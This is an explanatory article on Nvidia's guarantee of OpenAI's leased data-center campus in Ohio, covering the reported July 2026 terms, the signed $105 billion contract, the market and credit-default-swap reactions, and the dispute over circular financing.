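# Nvidia's guarantee of OpenAI's Ohio data-center lease and the dispute over circular financing

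## What Nvidia was reported to be offering in July 2026

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, plans to lease a very large data center in southern Ohio, and Nvidia, which designs the chips that would fill it, has promised to cover part of the cost if OpenAI does not pay. This kind of promise is called a guarantee, though the press often calls it a "backstop". The Wall Street Journal reported on 26 July 2026 that the companies were discussing a guarantee of about $250 billion. Nvidia's shares were down 4.5% by late the next morning, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal*, and an argument began over whether Nvidia was in effect paying for its own sales. On 17 August, Nvidia signed a smaller guarantee of up to $105 billion, according to Rooprai and Bautzer's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*. The July proposal and the August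 contract also differ in other terms, and many of the early criticisms were about terms that later changed.

### The site and the four parties

The site is federal land in Pike County, about 50 miles south of Columbus, where the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant enriched uranium for the US weapons program from 1954 until 2001. Decontamination is still going on, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia weighs $250 billion guarantee*. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) describes the government's plan to build 10 gigawatts of data centers on the land, along with 10 gigawatts of new power generation, 9.2 of them from natural gas. Bloomberg's *SoftBank Planning Giant Ohio AI Data Center Powered by Gas* (2026) estimates that one gigawatt can power roughly 750,000 homes, so the finished campus would draw as much power as about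 7.5 million homes. The first phase, due in 2028, is about 800 megawatts, or 8% of the total.

SB Energy, the developer and prospective landlord, belongs to SoftBank, the Japanese technology investment group. An affiliate leases the site from the Department of Energy, and SB Energy has agreed to pay for faster cleanup and for $4.2 billion of new transmission infrastructure. Under the terms in the U.S. Department of Energy's *The Department of Energy is Ensuring Affordable Energy Access in Ohio* (2026), the project must also pay for its new power plants and lines whether or not it uses the power. SoftBank has more than $130 billion of debt, according to Tom's Hardware. Given these commitments and its parent's debt, SB Energy needs a tenant that lenders trust to pay the rent.

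OpenAI wanted computing capacity under its own control. Until then it had rented from Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, and Ohio would be its first site as a direct tenant. Tom's Hardware, citing the Journal, puts OpenAI's projected spending on computing at around $750 billion through 2030, up from roughly $600 billion earlier in the year. OpenAI and the SoftBank group had already invested in each other. OpenAI put $500 million into SB Energy in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026), and SoftBank put $30 billion into OpenAI the following month.

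The US government has an unusual role because it controls both the land and the electricity. Japan agreed to put $33.3 billion into the gas plants under a trade deal that lowered US tariffs. According to GovConWire's *NVIDIA Eyes $250B Guarantee for OpenAI Lease*, the US government will pay SB Energy a fee to run the plants, and the two governments will share the proceeds from selling the power until Japan has its money back, after which the American share rises to 90%. In March, officials spoke of jobs, lower power prices and winning "the AI race". They also had a financial reason to want a large, long-term tenant, since the government would be selling the power. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was helping to decide which company would get that power.

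OpenAI was one of several candidates. Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had all spoken to Lutnick in the weeks before the July report. Nvidia wanted years of assured demand for its chips, and a campus leased to Google or Anthropic might have held much less of its hardware. Google designs its own AI chips, and Anthropic was expanding on chips from Broadcom, an Nvidia competitor, with $35 billion of outside financing. This is an obvious commercial reason for the guarantee, though nobody involved has given it.

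### The reports of June and July

The Information, a technology news site, published the first account on 9 June, citing two people with direct knowledge of the talks. *OpenAI weighs leasing Ohio data center with Nvidia backing, The Information reports* (Dey, 2026), Reuters' summary of that account, already describes most of the deal's structure. OpenAI would take a 20-year lease and control the equipment inside, but start paying only once the site was operating. Nvidia would supply the hardware and guarantee both OpenAI's lease and SB Energy's financing. The whole campus could cost at least $500 billion. Lee, writing for the news site Bloomingbit, adds from the same report that OpenAI would buy $350 billion of AI equipment and had already taken on $665 billion of lease obligations elsewhere.

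The Journal's story of 26 July gave a size for the guarantee, which the June summaries had not, and that is probably why it had so much more effect. The Straits Times' *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $322b financing for data centre* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars, carries Reuters' account of the story. Nvidia would guarantee roughly $250 billion, covering the data center lease and the construction debt. Its backing would go to financing vehicles, which are separate entities through which the project borrows. The guarantee would exclude the chips, but Nvidia was separately discussing how to finance OpenAI's purchases of them, worth up to $350 billion. The two sums total $600 billion, which fits the Journal's estimate that the project would cost more than $500 billion with chips included. They were different proposals, though, so $600 billion is not the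 size of the July guarantee.

Very little of this was confirmed. Reuters could not verify the story, and Nvidia, OpenAI and the Commerce Department did not respond to its questions. The terms were unsettled and the talks could still have collapsed. The Next Web's *Nvidia in talks to backstop $250bn of OpenAI’s data-centre financing* notes that the fee Nvidia would charge was not public, and describes the $250 billion figure as resting on a single weekend report, although Axios credits Bloomberg with reporting the plan too. BTW Media lists gaps that matter more for judging the risk: which payments Nvidia would cover, for how long, and what would oblige it to pay. Without those facts, it is hard to estimate from the $250 billion figure what Nvidia might lose. Some coverage also got the basic form of the support wrong. SiliconANGLE, for instance, described a $250 billion loan to OpenAI, but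 the Journal's sources described a guarantee covering a lease as well as debt.

### Why a landlord's lenders care about the tenant

A developer such as SB Energy borrows much of the cost of a data center before anyone has moved in. It expects to repay the loan from the rent, so lenders look closely at the tenant. If the tenant stops paying in the sixth year of a 20-year lease, the developer has a building with no income, and the lenders have to wait for a new tenant, who may pay less, or sell the property for whatever they can get. A 10-gigawatt campus in rural Ohio has few other possible tenants.

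A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to pay what it owes. Ratings of BBB- or better count as investment grade, which many lenders require. OpenAI, which is privately held and has yet to make a profit, had no investment-grade rating. The Next Web wrote that this makes borrowing at this scale "expensive and, in places, impossible".

Lenders need an interest rate that matches what they could earn on a safe investment and also covers their expected loss, which is the chance of default multiplied by the share of the loan they would not recover. They usually want an additional return for bearing the uncertainty. A financially weak tenant raises the chance of default, and therefore the interest rate.

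With a guarantor, the lenders lose money only if both the tenant and the guarantor fail to pay. If the guarantor is much stronger financially than the tenant, the lenders can mostly disregard the tenant's credit. According to *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026), Nvidia's balance sheet would substitute for the credit rating OpenAI lacked, and lenders could price the debt on Nvidia's credit. How much safer the guarantee makes the lenders depends on whether the same bad news would hurt both companies at once.

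To illustrate with invented rates, suppose SB Energy borrows $10 billion. Lenders relying on OpenAI alone ask for 9% a year, or $900 million in interest. With Nvidia's guarantee they accept 6%, or $600 million. The guarantee saves $300 million a year, or $6 billion over 20 years if SB Energy repays none of the principal in that time. SB Energy might keep some of the saving, pass some to OpenAI as lower rent, and pay Nvidia a fee of 1% of the loan, or $100 million a year. The guarantee moves the risk that OpenAI will fail to pay from the lenders to Nvidia without reducing it.

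OpenAI would owe no rent until the site was running, so a guarantee of the lease alone might have left lenders exposed during the years of construction. That is presumably why the talks also covered SB Energy's construction debt. The missing terms matter because lenders will charge Nvidia's rate only for payments that Nvidia has promised to make. If the guarantee ended halfway through the lease, they would judge the later years on OpenAI's credit.

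### Vendor financing and the loop

Nvidia was considering a form of vendor financing, in which a supplier lends to, invests in or guarantees a customer so that the customer can buy its products. This is an ordinary practice, used for example by carmakers that lend buyers the price of a car. Circular financing is a looser term for an arrangement in which a company's money or credit supports a customer that then spends on that company's products. The two overlap almost entirely, but people who say "circular" are generally worried that the supplier's sales look healthier than real demand would make them. *Pledge to invest $100 billion in OpenAI was ‘never a commitment’* (Wu and Lichtenberg, 2026) describes investors asking whether such partnerships "may be artificially propping up demand". Axios reports a related worry, that when buyer and seller are tied together like this, trouble at one spreads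 to the other.

In Ohio, the loop would have started with Nvidia promising SB Energy's lenders that they would be repaid. With that assurance, the lenders would lend SB Energy the money to build the campus. OpenAI would rent the campus and buy Nvidia's chips to fill it. Nvidia would record the sales as revenue, and its profits would help maintain the strong credit that made its promise valuable to the lenders.

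The financing in the July proposal would have been only loosely circular. The debt would have paid for construction, and most of that money would have gone to builders and equipment makers. Nvidia would have got its return later, when OpenAI bought chips with money from another source. If Nvidia had also financed up to $350 billion of purchases of its own hardware, as discussed in separate talks, that support would have come directly back to it as sales.

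The form of the support also matters, because a supplier can lose money in different ways. If Nvidia buys shares in OpenAI, it pays cash immediately, and OpenAI never has to repay it. Nvidia gains if the shares rise and can lose no more than it paid. If Nvidia lends, it also pays cash immediately, but OpenAI must repay the loan with interest and pay its lenders before its shareholders. The most Nvidia can gain is the interest, and the most it can lose is the loan plus any unpaid interest. A guarantee requires no cash at the start. Nvidia collects a fee, or simply the chip orders, and takes on a contingent liability, an obligation that falls due only if a stated event happens. The guarantee may cost nothing for years and then cost a great deal all at once, when the customer is in trouble and probably not buying many chips.

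### Nvidia's earlier support for OpenAI

By July 2026 Nvidia had already tried the first of these. On 22 September 2025 it signed a letter of intent with OpenAI for at least 10 gigawatts of data centers running Nvidia systems. According to the announcement (NVIDIA, 2025), Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages as each gigawatt went into service. Spread evenly, that would be $10 billion a gigawatt. The first gigawatt was due in the second half of 2026, and the companies said they looked forward to settling the details "in the coming weeks".

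Soon afterwards, in October 2025, the Journal reported that Nvidia had discussed guaranteeing some of OpenAI's loans. TipRanks' *Nvidia Stock Tests Investor Nerves as It Considers Guaranteeing OpenAI Loans* summarizes that story and also refers to a $350 billion arrangement for OpenAI to lease up to five million Nvidia chips. The 2026 chip talks involved the same sum, but it is unclear whether the two are connected. The idea of Nvidia backing OpenAI's debts was at least nine months old when it drew so much attention in July 2026.

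On 30 January 2026 the Journal reported that the $100 billion plan had stalled after some people inside Nvidia expressed doubts, and that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had privately criticized OpenAI's business approach as undisciplined. Huang called the suggestion that he was unhappy with OpenAI "nonsense", but on 1 February he told reporters in Taipei that the $100 billion "was never a commitment" and that Nvidia would invest "one step at a time". His account fit the original wording, since a letter of intent sets out a plan and Nvidia's announcement had said "intends" and "up to". But Nvidia had also put the $100 billion near the top of its press release, and many people had taken it for a promise.

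OpenAI got $30 billion from Nvidia as part of $110 billion of new investment, which OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced on 27 February. The round also included $30 billion from SoftBank and $50 billion from Amazon, and it valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money. It later grew to $122 billion, which raised the valuation to $852 billion. Much of this money was likely to return to Nvidia. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has said that the company spends the funds it raises mainly on Nvidia's GPUs, the processors that run AI models, according to The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (2026). Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Huang Rules Out $100 Billion OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Huang told a Morgan Stanley conference on 4 March that investing the full $100 billion was "probably not in the cards", because OpenAI was planning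 to sell shares to the public, potentially by the end of the year.

Nvidia had already guaranteed leases for other partners, according to figures Tom's Hardware found in the company's quarterly filings. The first such guarantee, from the autumn of 2025, was capped at $860 million, with $470 million held in escrow (an account held by a third party) to absorb losses. Nvidia could also take over that lease and either use the building or sublet it. By the first quarter of its 2027 fiscal year, the most Nvidia could owe on all its guarantees of partners' leases was $3.5 billion, with $712 million in escrow. The guarantee under discussion for Ohio was about 71 times that maximum.

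## How shares, credit markets and the press reacted

### The fall in Nvidia's shares

The Journal published its story on a Sunday, so investors first traded on it on Monday 27 July. Nvidia's shares fell 4.99% that day, or $10.33, to $196.51, according to the Indian brokerage HDFC Sky. InvestmentNews' *Apple closes in on $5T to reclaim most valuable company title* (2026) puts Nvidia's market value after the fall at about $4.75 trillion, which implies a loss of roughly $250 billion from about $5 trillion on Friday. Apple, at about $4.94 trillion, replaced Nvidia as the world's most valuable company.

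By coincidence, the loss in market value almost equals the reported $250 billion guarantee. If the guarantee alone explained the fall, shareholders would have been expecting Nvidia to pay the full amount and recover nothing. That is hard to believe, because any payments would probably have been spread over years and the campus would still have been worth something to another tenant. Some of the loss must have had other causes, such as new doubts about future chip sales or news unrelated to Ohio.

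Nvidia's shares had also been falling before 27 July. Axios (2026) calculated that they had lost about $950 billion in value, or roughly 17%, since their peak in May. About a quarter of that loss came on 27 July.

The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, rose only 0.02%, although most of its members gained. Microsoft rose 1.9% and Alphabet, Google's parent, rose 2.1%, according to ABC News' *Stocks drift on Wall Street and crude oil prices drop* (2026), an Associated Press report. But the PHLX index of chip stocks fell 2.2%, to 21% below its record of 22 June, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends mixed as investors focus on tech earnings* (2026).

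Subtracting the chip index's move from Nvidia's gives a crude estimate of how much Nvidia's own news affected its shares. Nvidia did about 2.8 percentage points worse than the index, a difference of about $140 billion in market value. The true effect could be larger, because Nvidia is part of the index and anything that raises doubts about its sales also hurts its suppliers. It could also be smaller, since shares often move by a percentage point or two for no clear reason.

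Share prices fell much further in South Korea the next day. InvestmentNews reported that the Kospi, the main index, dropped more than 10%, with SK Hynix down more than 14% and Samsung Electronics more than 13%. It linked the rout to worries about circular financing and Chinese competition. The competition particularly affects SK Hynix and Samsung because both make memory chips. On 27 July a Chinese memory maker, CXMT, had started trading in Shanghai and risen so fast that it became China's most valuable listed company. The Korean losses are therefore weak evidence of how investors viewed the Ohio guarantee.

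### What the price of a credit default swap means

On 27 July the price of five years of default protection on Nvidia's debt reached a record 82 basis points, or 0.82% of the amount insured per year, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia announced $750bn of AI deals. Its own credit market flinched*, which takes the figure from Bloomberg and the data company ICE. This protection is sold through credit default swaps, which work like insurance. The buyer pays a yearly fee, and the seller makes up the loss on the bonds if the company defaults. At 82 basis points, insuring $10 million of Nvidia's bonds costs $82,000 a year.

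The price can be turned into a rough chance of default. Bondholders usually recover something when a company fails, and traders conventionally assume 40%. The seller of a $10 million contract would then owe $6 million. To break even, the seller needs the yearly fee to match the yearly expected loss:

chance of default × $6,000,000 = $82,000

The implied chance of default is about 1.4% a year, or nearly 7% over five years. This estimate depends on how much bondholders are assumed to recover. If they got back only 20%, the same price would imply about 1% a year.

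These figures almost certainly overstate the real chance that Nvidia would default. The calculation assumes that sellers only break even, but they want extra for the risk, especially since Nvidia would be most likely to default in a crisis that was also hurting their other investments. If the real chance were 0.2% a year, the expected loss on $10 million would be $12,000, and the other $70,000 of the fee would compensate sellers for risk and for the difficulty of trading the contract. S&P Global's *What Do Credit Default Swaps in the Technology Sector Signal* (2026) also says that a rising CDS price for technology companies in general shows that investors want more compensation, and does not mean that default is near.

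The market for Nvidia's CDS has also been very small. Around the turn of the year, contracts on Nvidia covered $35 million of debt, compared with $14.1 billion for Oracle, according to figures in IFR, a trade publication on capital markets. Trading has probably grown since then, but in a market that small a few buyers can move the price a lot. Some buyers may have been hedging large loans to weaker AI companies rather than worrying about an Nvidia default, since the price of protection on Nvidia is likely to rise if the whole industry gets into trouble.

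### Most of the rise came before the Ohio report

Nvidia's CDS price roughly doubled over the course of July. gmt8press' *Swiss bank* (2026), citing S&P Global data, puts it at 42 basis points on 20 May, and The Next Web's *Nvidia calms its own credit market* puts it at around 40 at the start of July. The Next Web article describes the climb to 82 as the sharpest single-day move since trading began, which is easy to misread as saying that the price doubled in a day. On 27 July itself, the price rose by about 14 basis points at its widest, according to 龙's *英伟达CDS创纪录飙升，甲骨文遭降级*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, so it must have been near 68 before the market could react to the Journal's story.

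| Date in 2026 | CDS price (basis points) | Yearly cost of insuring $10 million | Implied yearly chance of default, with 40% recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | 42 | $42,000 | 0.7% |
| Start of July | about 40 | $40,000 | 0.7% |
| Before trading on 27 July | about 68 | $68,000 | 1.1% |
| Peak on 27 July | about 82 | $82,000 | 1.4% |

About two-thirds of July's increase came before the report. The remaining third, 14 basis points, was still the largest rise within a day since active trading in the contract began in November 2025.

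In June Nvidia sold bonds for the first time since 2021, which also added to the number of bondholders who might want insurance. Axios' *AI debt boom ramps up with Nvidia bond sale* (2026) reported that the company aimed to raise about $20 billion, and it ended up selling $25 billion. By 17 July Fortune (2026) was reporting that Wall Street had become less eager to lend for AI, after Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Oracle had issued more than $300 billion of bonds since the start of 2025.

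CDS prices were rising across the industry too. fnnews' *Big Techs Sink Under Debt in the 'AI Bonanza'* (2026), a Korean account of a Financial Times report, lists records at Oracle, Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Broadcom and SpaceX as well as Nvidia. Oracle's price had reached 215 basis points, up from 144 at the start of the year, and S&P had cut its credit rating to BBB-, the lowest investment grade. Alphabet's stood at 67, according to Wallstreetcn. These companies had their own reasons for concern, and a guarantee by Nvidia in Ohio cannot explain why their prices had been climbing for weeks. (The Financial Times gave Nvidia's record as 79 basis points. The small difference from 82 probably comes from the data provider or the time of day.)

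Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* attributes Oracle's rise partly to cheap Chinese AI models, which could make renting out computing power less profitable. The same worry would apply to Nvidia, whose sales depend on customers continuing to build data centers.

### What else was in the news

Daily prices cannot separate investors' reaction to the Ohio guarantee from their reaction to at least two other large Nvidia deals they had to consider on Monday 27 July. Late on the previous Friday, Nvidia had announced a plan with SK Group, the parent of SK Hynix, that it valued at more than $500 billion. The two companies would build more than two gigawatts of AI data centers in Korea. Nvidia also said it would invest $1 billion in Naver, a Korean internet company, to help pay for a data center. On Monday it announced a partnership, reportedly worth $5 billion, with Safe Superintelligence,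 the AI company started by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. All three deals tied Nvidia more closely to its customers, so anyone who disliked the Ohio guarantee for that reason would probably have disliked these as well.

Technology shares had been weak since 23 July, when investors reacted badly to results from Alphabet and Tesla that showed heavy spending on AI. Alphabet had spent more cash than it brought in for the first time since it went public in 2004. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Apple were due to publish results later in the week, and some shareholders may have wanted to hold fewer shares before then. There was also a report that China had begun making its own DUV machines, which print circuits onto chips.

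Interest rates explain the market's behavior less well. Traders put the chance that the Federal Reserve would raise rates that Wednesday at more than one in three, and Bill Merz of US Bank Asset Management suggested that this accounted for some of the market's behavior. But on 27 July oil prices fell sharply and the yield on ten-year US government bonds slipped from 4.69% to 4.65%. Both moves should have helped expensive technology shares.

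Nvidia's market losses were unusual and came right after the Ohio report, which suggests that the report mattered. Its shares fell more than twice as much as the chip index on the first trading day after the story, while Microsoft and Alphabet rose, and its CDS had its biggest rise on record. Morningstar's *Nvidia* attributes the fall in the shares "presumably" to the news, and that caution seems about right. The report probably caused a good part of the one-day moves in both markets, but it had much less to do with the rise in Nvidia's CDS over the whole of July or the slide in its shares since May.

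### Why credit moved less than shares

Bondholders lost far less than shareholders, even though the price of Nvidia's CDS reached a record. The shares fell 5%, while a five-year Nvidia bond would have lost only about 0.6% of its price if its yield had risen by the same 14 basis points as the CDS. Lenders are paid before shareholders, so a company can lose a large part of its expected profit and still have plenty left to repay its debts.

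*What Has the AI Sell-Off Looked like for Credit?* (2026), published by the financial data company MSCI on 30 July, found the same pattern at other firms, with credit markets reacting much less than share prices to the sell-off that began on 23 July. The study covers Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which are Nvidia's customers, but not Nvidia itself. MSCI attributes the muted credit reaction to the companies' balance sheets, which are generally so strong that default remains a very remote possibility, although Oracle is in a weaker position than the rest.

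MSCI also found a less reassuring pattern in credit spreads, the extra yield that lenders demand over a safe bond. Since 21 July, the spreads of every company in the study except Apple had tended to rise when its shares fell. This is normal for companies with weak credit, because bad news makes default noticeably more likely, but the link is usually faint for very safe companies. MSCI suggests that investors had started treating the shares and bonds as parts of one bet on AI. If they were treating Nvidia the same way, its CDS would have risen on any bad news about AI, even news that hardly affected its ability to pay its debts.

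### How the press framed the story

Most of the coverage drew on reporting by the Journal and Bloomberg. The Journal's story was mostly factual claims from unnamed sources, with little comment on whether the guarantee was wise.

Bloomberg reporters Dina Bass and Winnie Hsu covered the Ohio guarantee as part of a larger story about Nvidia's dealmaking. Perfil's *Megaacuerdos de Nvidia reavivan temores por el financiamiento circular en la IA* (2026) carries their article in Spanish, under a headline about megadeals reviving fears of circular financing. It puts the potential value of Nvidia's new deals at more than $750 billion. La República's *Acuerdos millonarios de Nvidia avivan temores de financiación circular en IA* (2026) runs the story under a summary line warning that such deals can distort companies' incentives in many industries, which is a judgment rather than reported news.

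The $750 billion total is a poor measure of how much Nvidia was supporting its customers. Two-thirds of it is the $500 billion SK plan. Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told Bloomberg Television that this figure included Nvidia's purchases of memory chips as well as SK's purchases of Nvidia computers. The other third is the Ohio guarantee, which was not yet agreed. The Next Web was therefore wrong to write in its headline that Nvidia had "announced" $750 billion of deals.

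Axios put the word "circular" in its headline and mixed reporting with comment. It reported two facts, the fall in the shares and the rise in the CDS. It inferred that prices had moved because circular deals had "soured the debt market", and argued that these deals could create risks for the whole financial system. The Next Web quoted two fund managers with similar concerns. One of them, Billy Leung of Global X, saw the guarantee as evidence of "funding strain" as much as of demand for AI.

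The Financial Times focused on debt. According to fnnews, its 27 July story was about record CDS prices across the technology industry and used the Ohio talks as one example. It quoted Manish Kabra of the bank Société Générale, who advised investors in hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, to watch CDS prices instead of earnings per share. The concern about debt is who loses money if AI companies cannot pay, whereas Bloomberg's concern about circular deals is mostly whether Nvidia's sales reflect real demand. A guarantee could create one of these problems without the other.

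Semafor's main piece was an opinion column, *AI labs flock to the Bank of Jensen* (Hoffman, 2026). Hoffman compared Nvidia to a parent co-signing the lease on a child's first apartment, and then to AIG, the insurer whose guarantees spread mortgage losses through the financial system before the 2008 crisis. She added that arrangements like this usually work out. She also wrote that the guarantee "will let" OpenAI lease the site, as if the deal were settled, when the companies had not agreed to anything. *AI ecosystem's 'circular' investment* (2026), from the German public broadcaster DW, was more even-handed and asked whether such investment was a risk or an advantage.

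### Prices in August

Nvidia's CDS price had fallen by 12 August. The Next Web, which did not report the size of the fall, attributed it to Huang's explanation that week that a separate $500 billion plan to finance AI hardware would rely mainly on outside investors' money. Even if that explanation caused the fall, it was not about the Ohio guarantee, so the fall does not show that investors had become comfortable with the guarantee.

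The shares seem to have recovered as well. The same article says that Nvidia "briefly" lost its position as the most valuable company when the shares fell in July, which implies that it had overtaken Apple again. The wider market rose, and the S&P 500 set a record in August. Its close of 7,652.86 on 24 August, reported in WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 8/24/2026* (2026), was 3.2% higher than on 27 July.

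After Nvidia signed the smaller guarantee on 17 August, much of the press described the deal as it had in July. Semafor's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion backstop for OpenAI data center* (2026) called it part of a "debt-fueled AI splurge". Fortune (2026) noted that the guarantee was $145 billion smaller than the one reported in July and linked the reduction to concern about circular financing. Investors' reaction may have influenced the terms, but Fortune offered no direct evidence, and neither company answered its questions.

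The easing in the CDS may not have lasted. *Nvidia is the lender because banks will not do it alone* (Mark, 2026), a post on a market blog, puts the price at about 83 basis points on 28 August, slightly above the July peak. The blog is a weak source, but if its figure is right, protection on Nvidia cost as much after the company had signed a $105 billion guarantee as it did when investors were expecting one of $250 billion. But Nvidia had been due to report its quarterly results two days earlier, so the guarantee was again one of several things that could have moved the price.

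## The case that the guarantee is circular and risky

Critics of the July proposal argued that OpenAI could not have leased the Ohio site on these terms without Nvidia's credit, so some of Nvidia's future sales there would depend on Nvidia's own promise. They also argued that the need for such a promise suggested money for AI projects was getting harder to raise, and that the guarantee would tie the two companies so closely that trouble at one would spread to the other. Different people made different parts of this argument, and some were less critical than the headlines above their quotations.

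### Nvidia's rating in place of OpenAI's

Two days after the Journal's story, Liz Hoffman, Semafor's business and finance editor, wrote that because OpenAI has no investment-grade rating, Nvidia was "essentially lending its own". S&P had raised Nvidia's rating from AA- to AA in June, according to TMGM's *S&P Global Upgrades Nvidia Rating*. AA is two steps below the top rating and seven above the lowest investment grade.

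The Journal wrote, in a passage that Axios quotes, that Nvidia's backing would let the developer, SB Energy, borrow "at more favorable terms" than if OpenAI had no backer. Nobody has reported what the lenders would have charged without a guarantee, or whether they would have lent at all.

The critics are very probably right that OpenAI needed help to get the terms under discussion for Ohio. In June, it was unable to close about $18 billion of financing for chips it was developing with Broadcom, according to BeInCrypto's *OpenAI's $18 Billion Chip Financing Trouble Rattles AI Boom Narrative*, which summarizes a report by The Information. That sum is about 7% of the proposed Ohio guarantee. The comparison is inexact because chips lose value much faster than buildings, and lenders may be more willing to lend against a building. But OpenAI had also never been the direct tenant of a site like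 this, and the owners of the data centers it had used before could rely on a stronger company's credit.

A guarantor's rating can also fall for reasons unrelated to the tenant. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November and the board reinstated him on 23 November, according to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026). Two days later S&P warned that it would very probably cut Nvidia's rating, citing greater governance risks, according to trend's *S&P droht Nvidia nach Führungswirren mit Herabstufung* (2026). S&P expected a cut of one step unless investigations or new revelations did more damage. A one-step cut would only return Nvidia to the rating it had until June and would pose little risk to the Ohio lenders, but they now have to follow the management of a company that is neither their borrower nor their tenant.

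### Sales that depend on the seller's promise

Gary Tan, a portfolio manager at Allspring Global Investments, said investors were worried that companies were increasingly using capital "to fund future AI customers", according to The Next Web, which cited Bloomberg's reporting. In the same statement, he also said Nvidia's investments "reinforce confidence" in the long-term expansion of AI.

Part of the worry is that Nvidia's guarantee deprives investors of an independent opinion on whether OpenAI can afford the chips it wants. When a customer borrows from a bank to buy chips, the bank has studied the customer and decided to risk its own money, so the sale is some evidence that the customer's business is sound. If Nvidia guarantees the debt, the bank mostly needs to study Nvidia instead.

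The August contract settled how firmly the guarantee would commit OpenAI to Nvidia's hardware, which had been unclear in July. Burke (2026), in *NVIDIA's Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI's Ohio Data Center*, argues that Nvidia got exclusivity in return for its support. Each new generation of hardware at the site could bring Nvidia $150–200 billion of revenue, according to figures that Sridharan and Raghavendra, in *The Guarantor of Last Resort*, take from Nvidia's August disclosures. Nvidia also agreed to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy. Sridharan and Raghavendra conclude that Nvidia has become "investor, guarantor, exclusive supplier and customer of last resort". Its role as customer of last resort comes mainly from other deals, in which Nvidia commits to pay for a minimum share of a smaller cloud company's capacity.

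However, not all of Nvidia's revenue from Ohio depends on the guarantee. If OpenAI had lost this site, it would probably have bought many Nvidia chips for other sites, and another tenant might have bought some for Ohio. The guarantee is responsible only for the sales that Nvidia would otherwise have lost, and no critic has estimated their size.

Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the US housing market before 2008, put the same objection more bluntly. "Around and around we go," he wrote on X, adding that Nvidia would guarantee $200 billion of OpenAI's spending on Nvidia chips. But the proposed guarantee excluded the chips. Burry was also short Nvidia, so he stood to profit if its shares fell. He had added to that position at $210.28 on the Friday before the story, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia may guarantee $250bn so OpenAI can afford the data centre* (2026). By Monday's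 close, the shares were 6.5% below that price.

The objection continued after the July terms changed. After Nvidia signed the smaller guarantee, Hong (2026) wrote in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* that Nvidia was increasingly helping to finance the infrastructure that creates demand for its chips. This also fairly describes the August contract, since the lower cap limits Nvidia's possible losses but the guarantee is still tied to its sales.

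### Whether money was getting harder to raise

The phrase "funding strain" comes from Billy Leung, a Global X investment strategist quoted by The Next Web. He argues that a tenant with easy access to money would not need its supplier to guarantee its lease. Ed Zitron, a technology commentator, went further, calling the deal "about as bearish as it gets".

Leung's point has good support from industry analysts. In *How to Price a GPU Loan*, published in mid-2026, SemiAnalysis writes that the main obstacle to building more AI computing was the supply of data centers in 2025 and chip production by early 2026. It expected financing to become one of the biggest obstacles, and gave this as the reason Nvidia had begun promising minimum revenues to neoclouds, the newer companies that rent out AI computing. Google had also guaranteed about $44 billion of other companies' data-center rent, according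 to The Next Web.

But difficulty raising money doesn't necessarily mean that demand is weak. SemiAnalysis also found that demand for some neoclouds' chips was so strong that customers' advance payments could cover the whole cost of a new computing cluster. Lenders may hesitate simply because the sums are enormous and the borrowers are young companies, even if the computing would sell easily. Leung's description of the guarantee as a sign of both strain and demand is consistent with this. Zitron's claim is not, and the evidence from July is too thin to support it.

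Tan pointed to a different danger, telling DW that long-term interest rates "may ultimately matter more than the availability of capital". AI companies expect most of their profits many years from now, and higher rates make those profits worth less today. A guarantee gives limited protection against higher rates because it can reduce the extra interest that lenders charge a weak tenant but cannot lower rates in general.

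### How trouble would spread

The fourth claim, which Axios made about circular deals in general, is that a problem for either company becomes a problem for both. If OpenAI's revenue grew too slowly for it to pay its rent, Nvidia would have to pay under the guarantee. Nvidia would also sell fewer chips to OpenAI, one of its largest customers, and its $30 billion investment in OpenAI would lose value. Critics consider the guarantee riskier than one for an unrelated company mainly because these losses would come at the same time.

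Problems at Nvidia could also hurt OpenAI. If Nvidia's profits fell sharply, perhaps because a competitor made better chips, lenders would trust its guarantee less. Any fixed-rate debt SB Energy had already raised would cost no more, but later phases of the campus would be harder to finance, and OpenAI might not get the capacity it had planned.

SoftBank is both an investor in OpenAI and the parent of SB Energy, the company building the campus. Zitron said SB Energy's role made the deal especially alarming, though he didn't explain why. One good reason for alarm is that SoftBank has borrowed heavily to invest in OpenAI. According to The Next Web, eight banks were backing a $40 billion loan for that purpose, and SoftBank had also sought to borrow against its OpenAI shares. If OpenAI failed, SB Energy would lose its tenant just as SoftBank's investment collapsed, so SoftBank would be in a poor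 position to help.

Oracle shows how dependence on OpenAI can affect another company's credit. When S&P cut Oracle's rating, it called OpenAI a "key credit risk", according to The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle*. OpenAI accounted for about half of Oracle's $638 billion of contractual obligations, and without OpenAI, Oracle would have huge data centers it could not fill. S&P considered Amazon, Google and Microsoft safer because they could use spare capacity for their own work. Nvidia resembles Oracle here because it has no cloud business large enough to fill the Ohio campus. But Nvidia's finances are far stronger than Oracle's, and S&P had upgraded it a month before the Ohio story.

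Tan, one of the critics whom reporters quoted most often, made a similar point on 5 August. He told DW that the links between AI companies are "real" but that the large providers' cash flows and balance sheets reduce the risk in the near term.

### AIG, General Electric and General Motors

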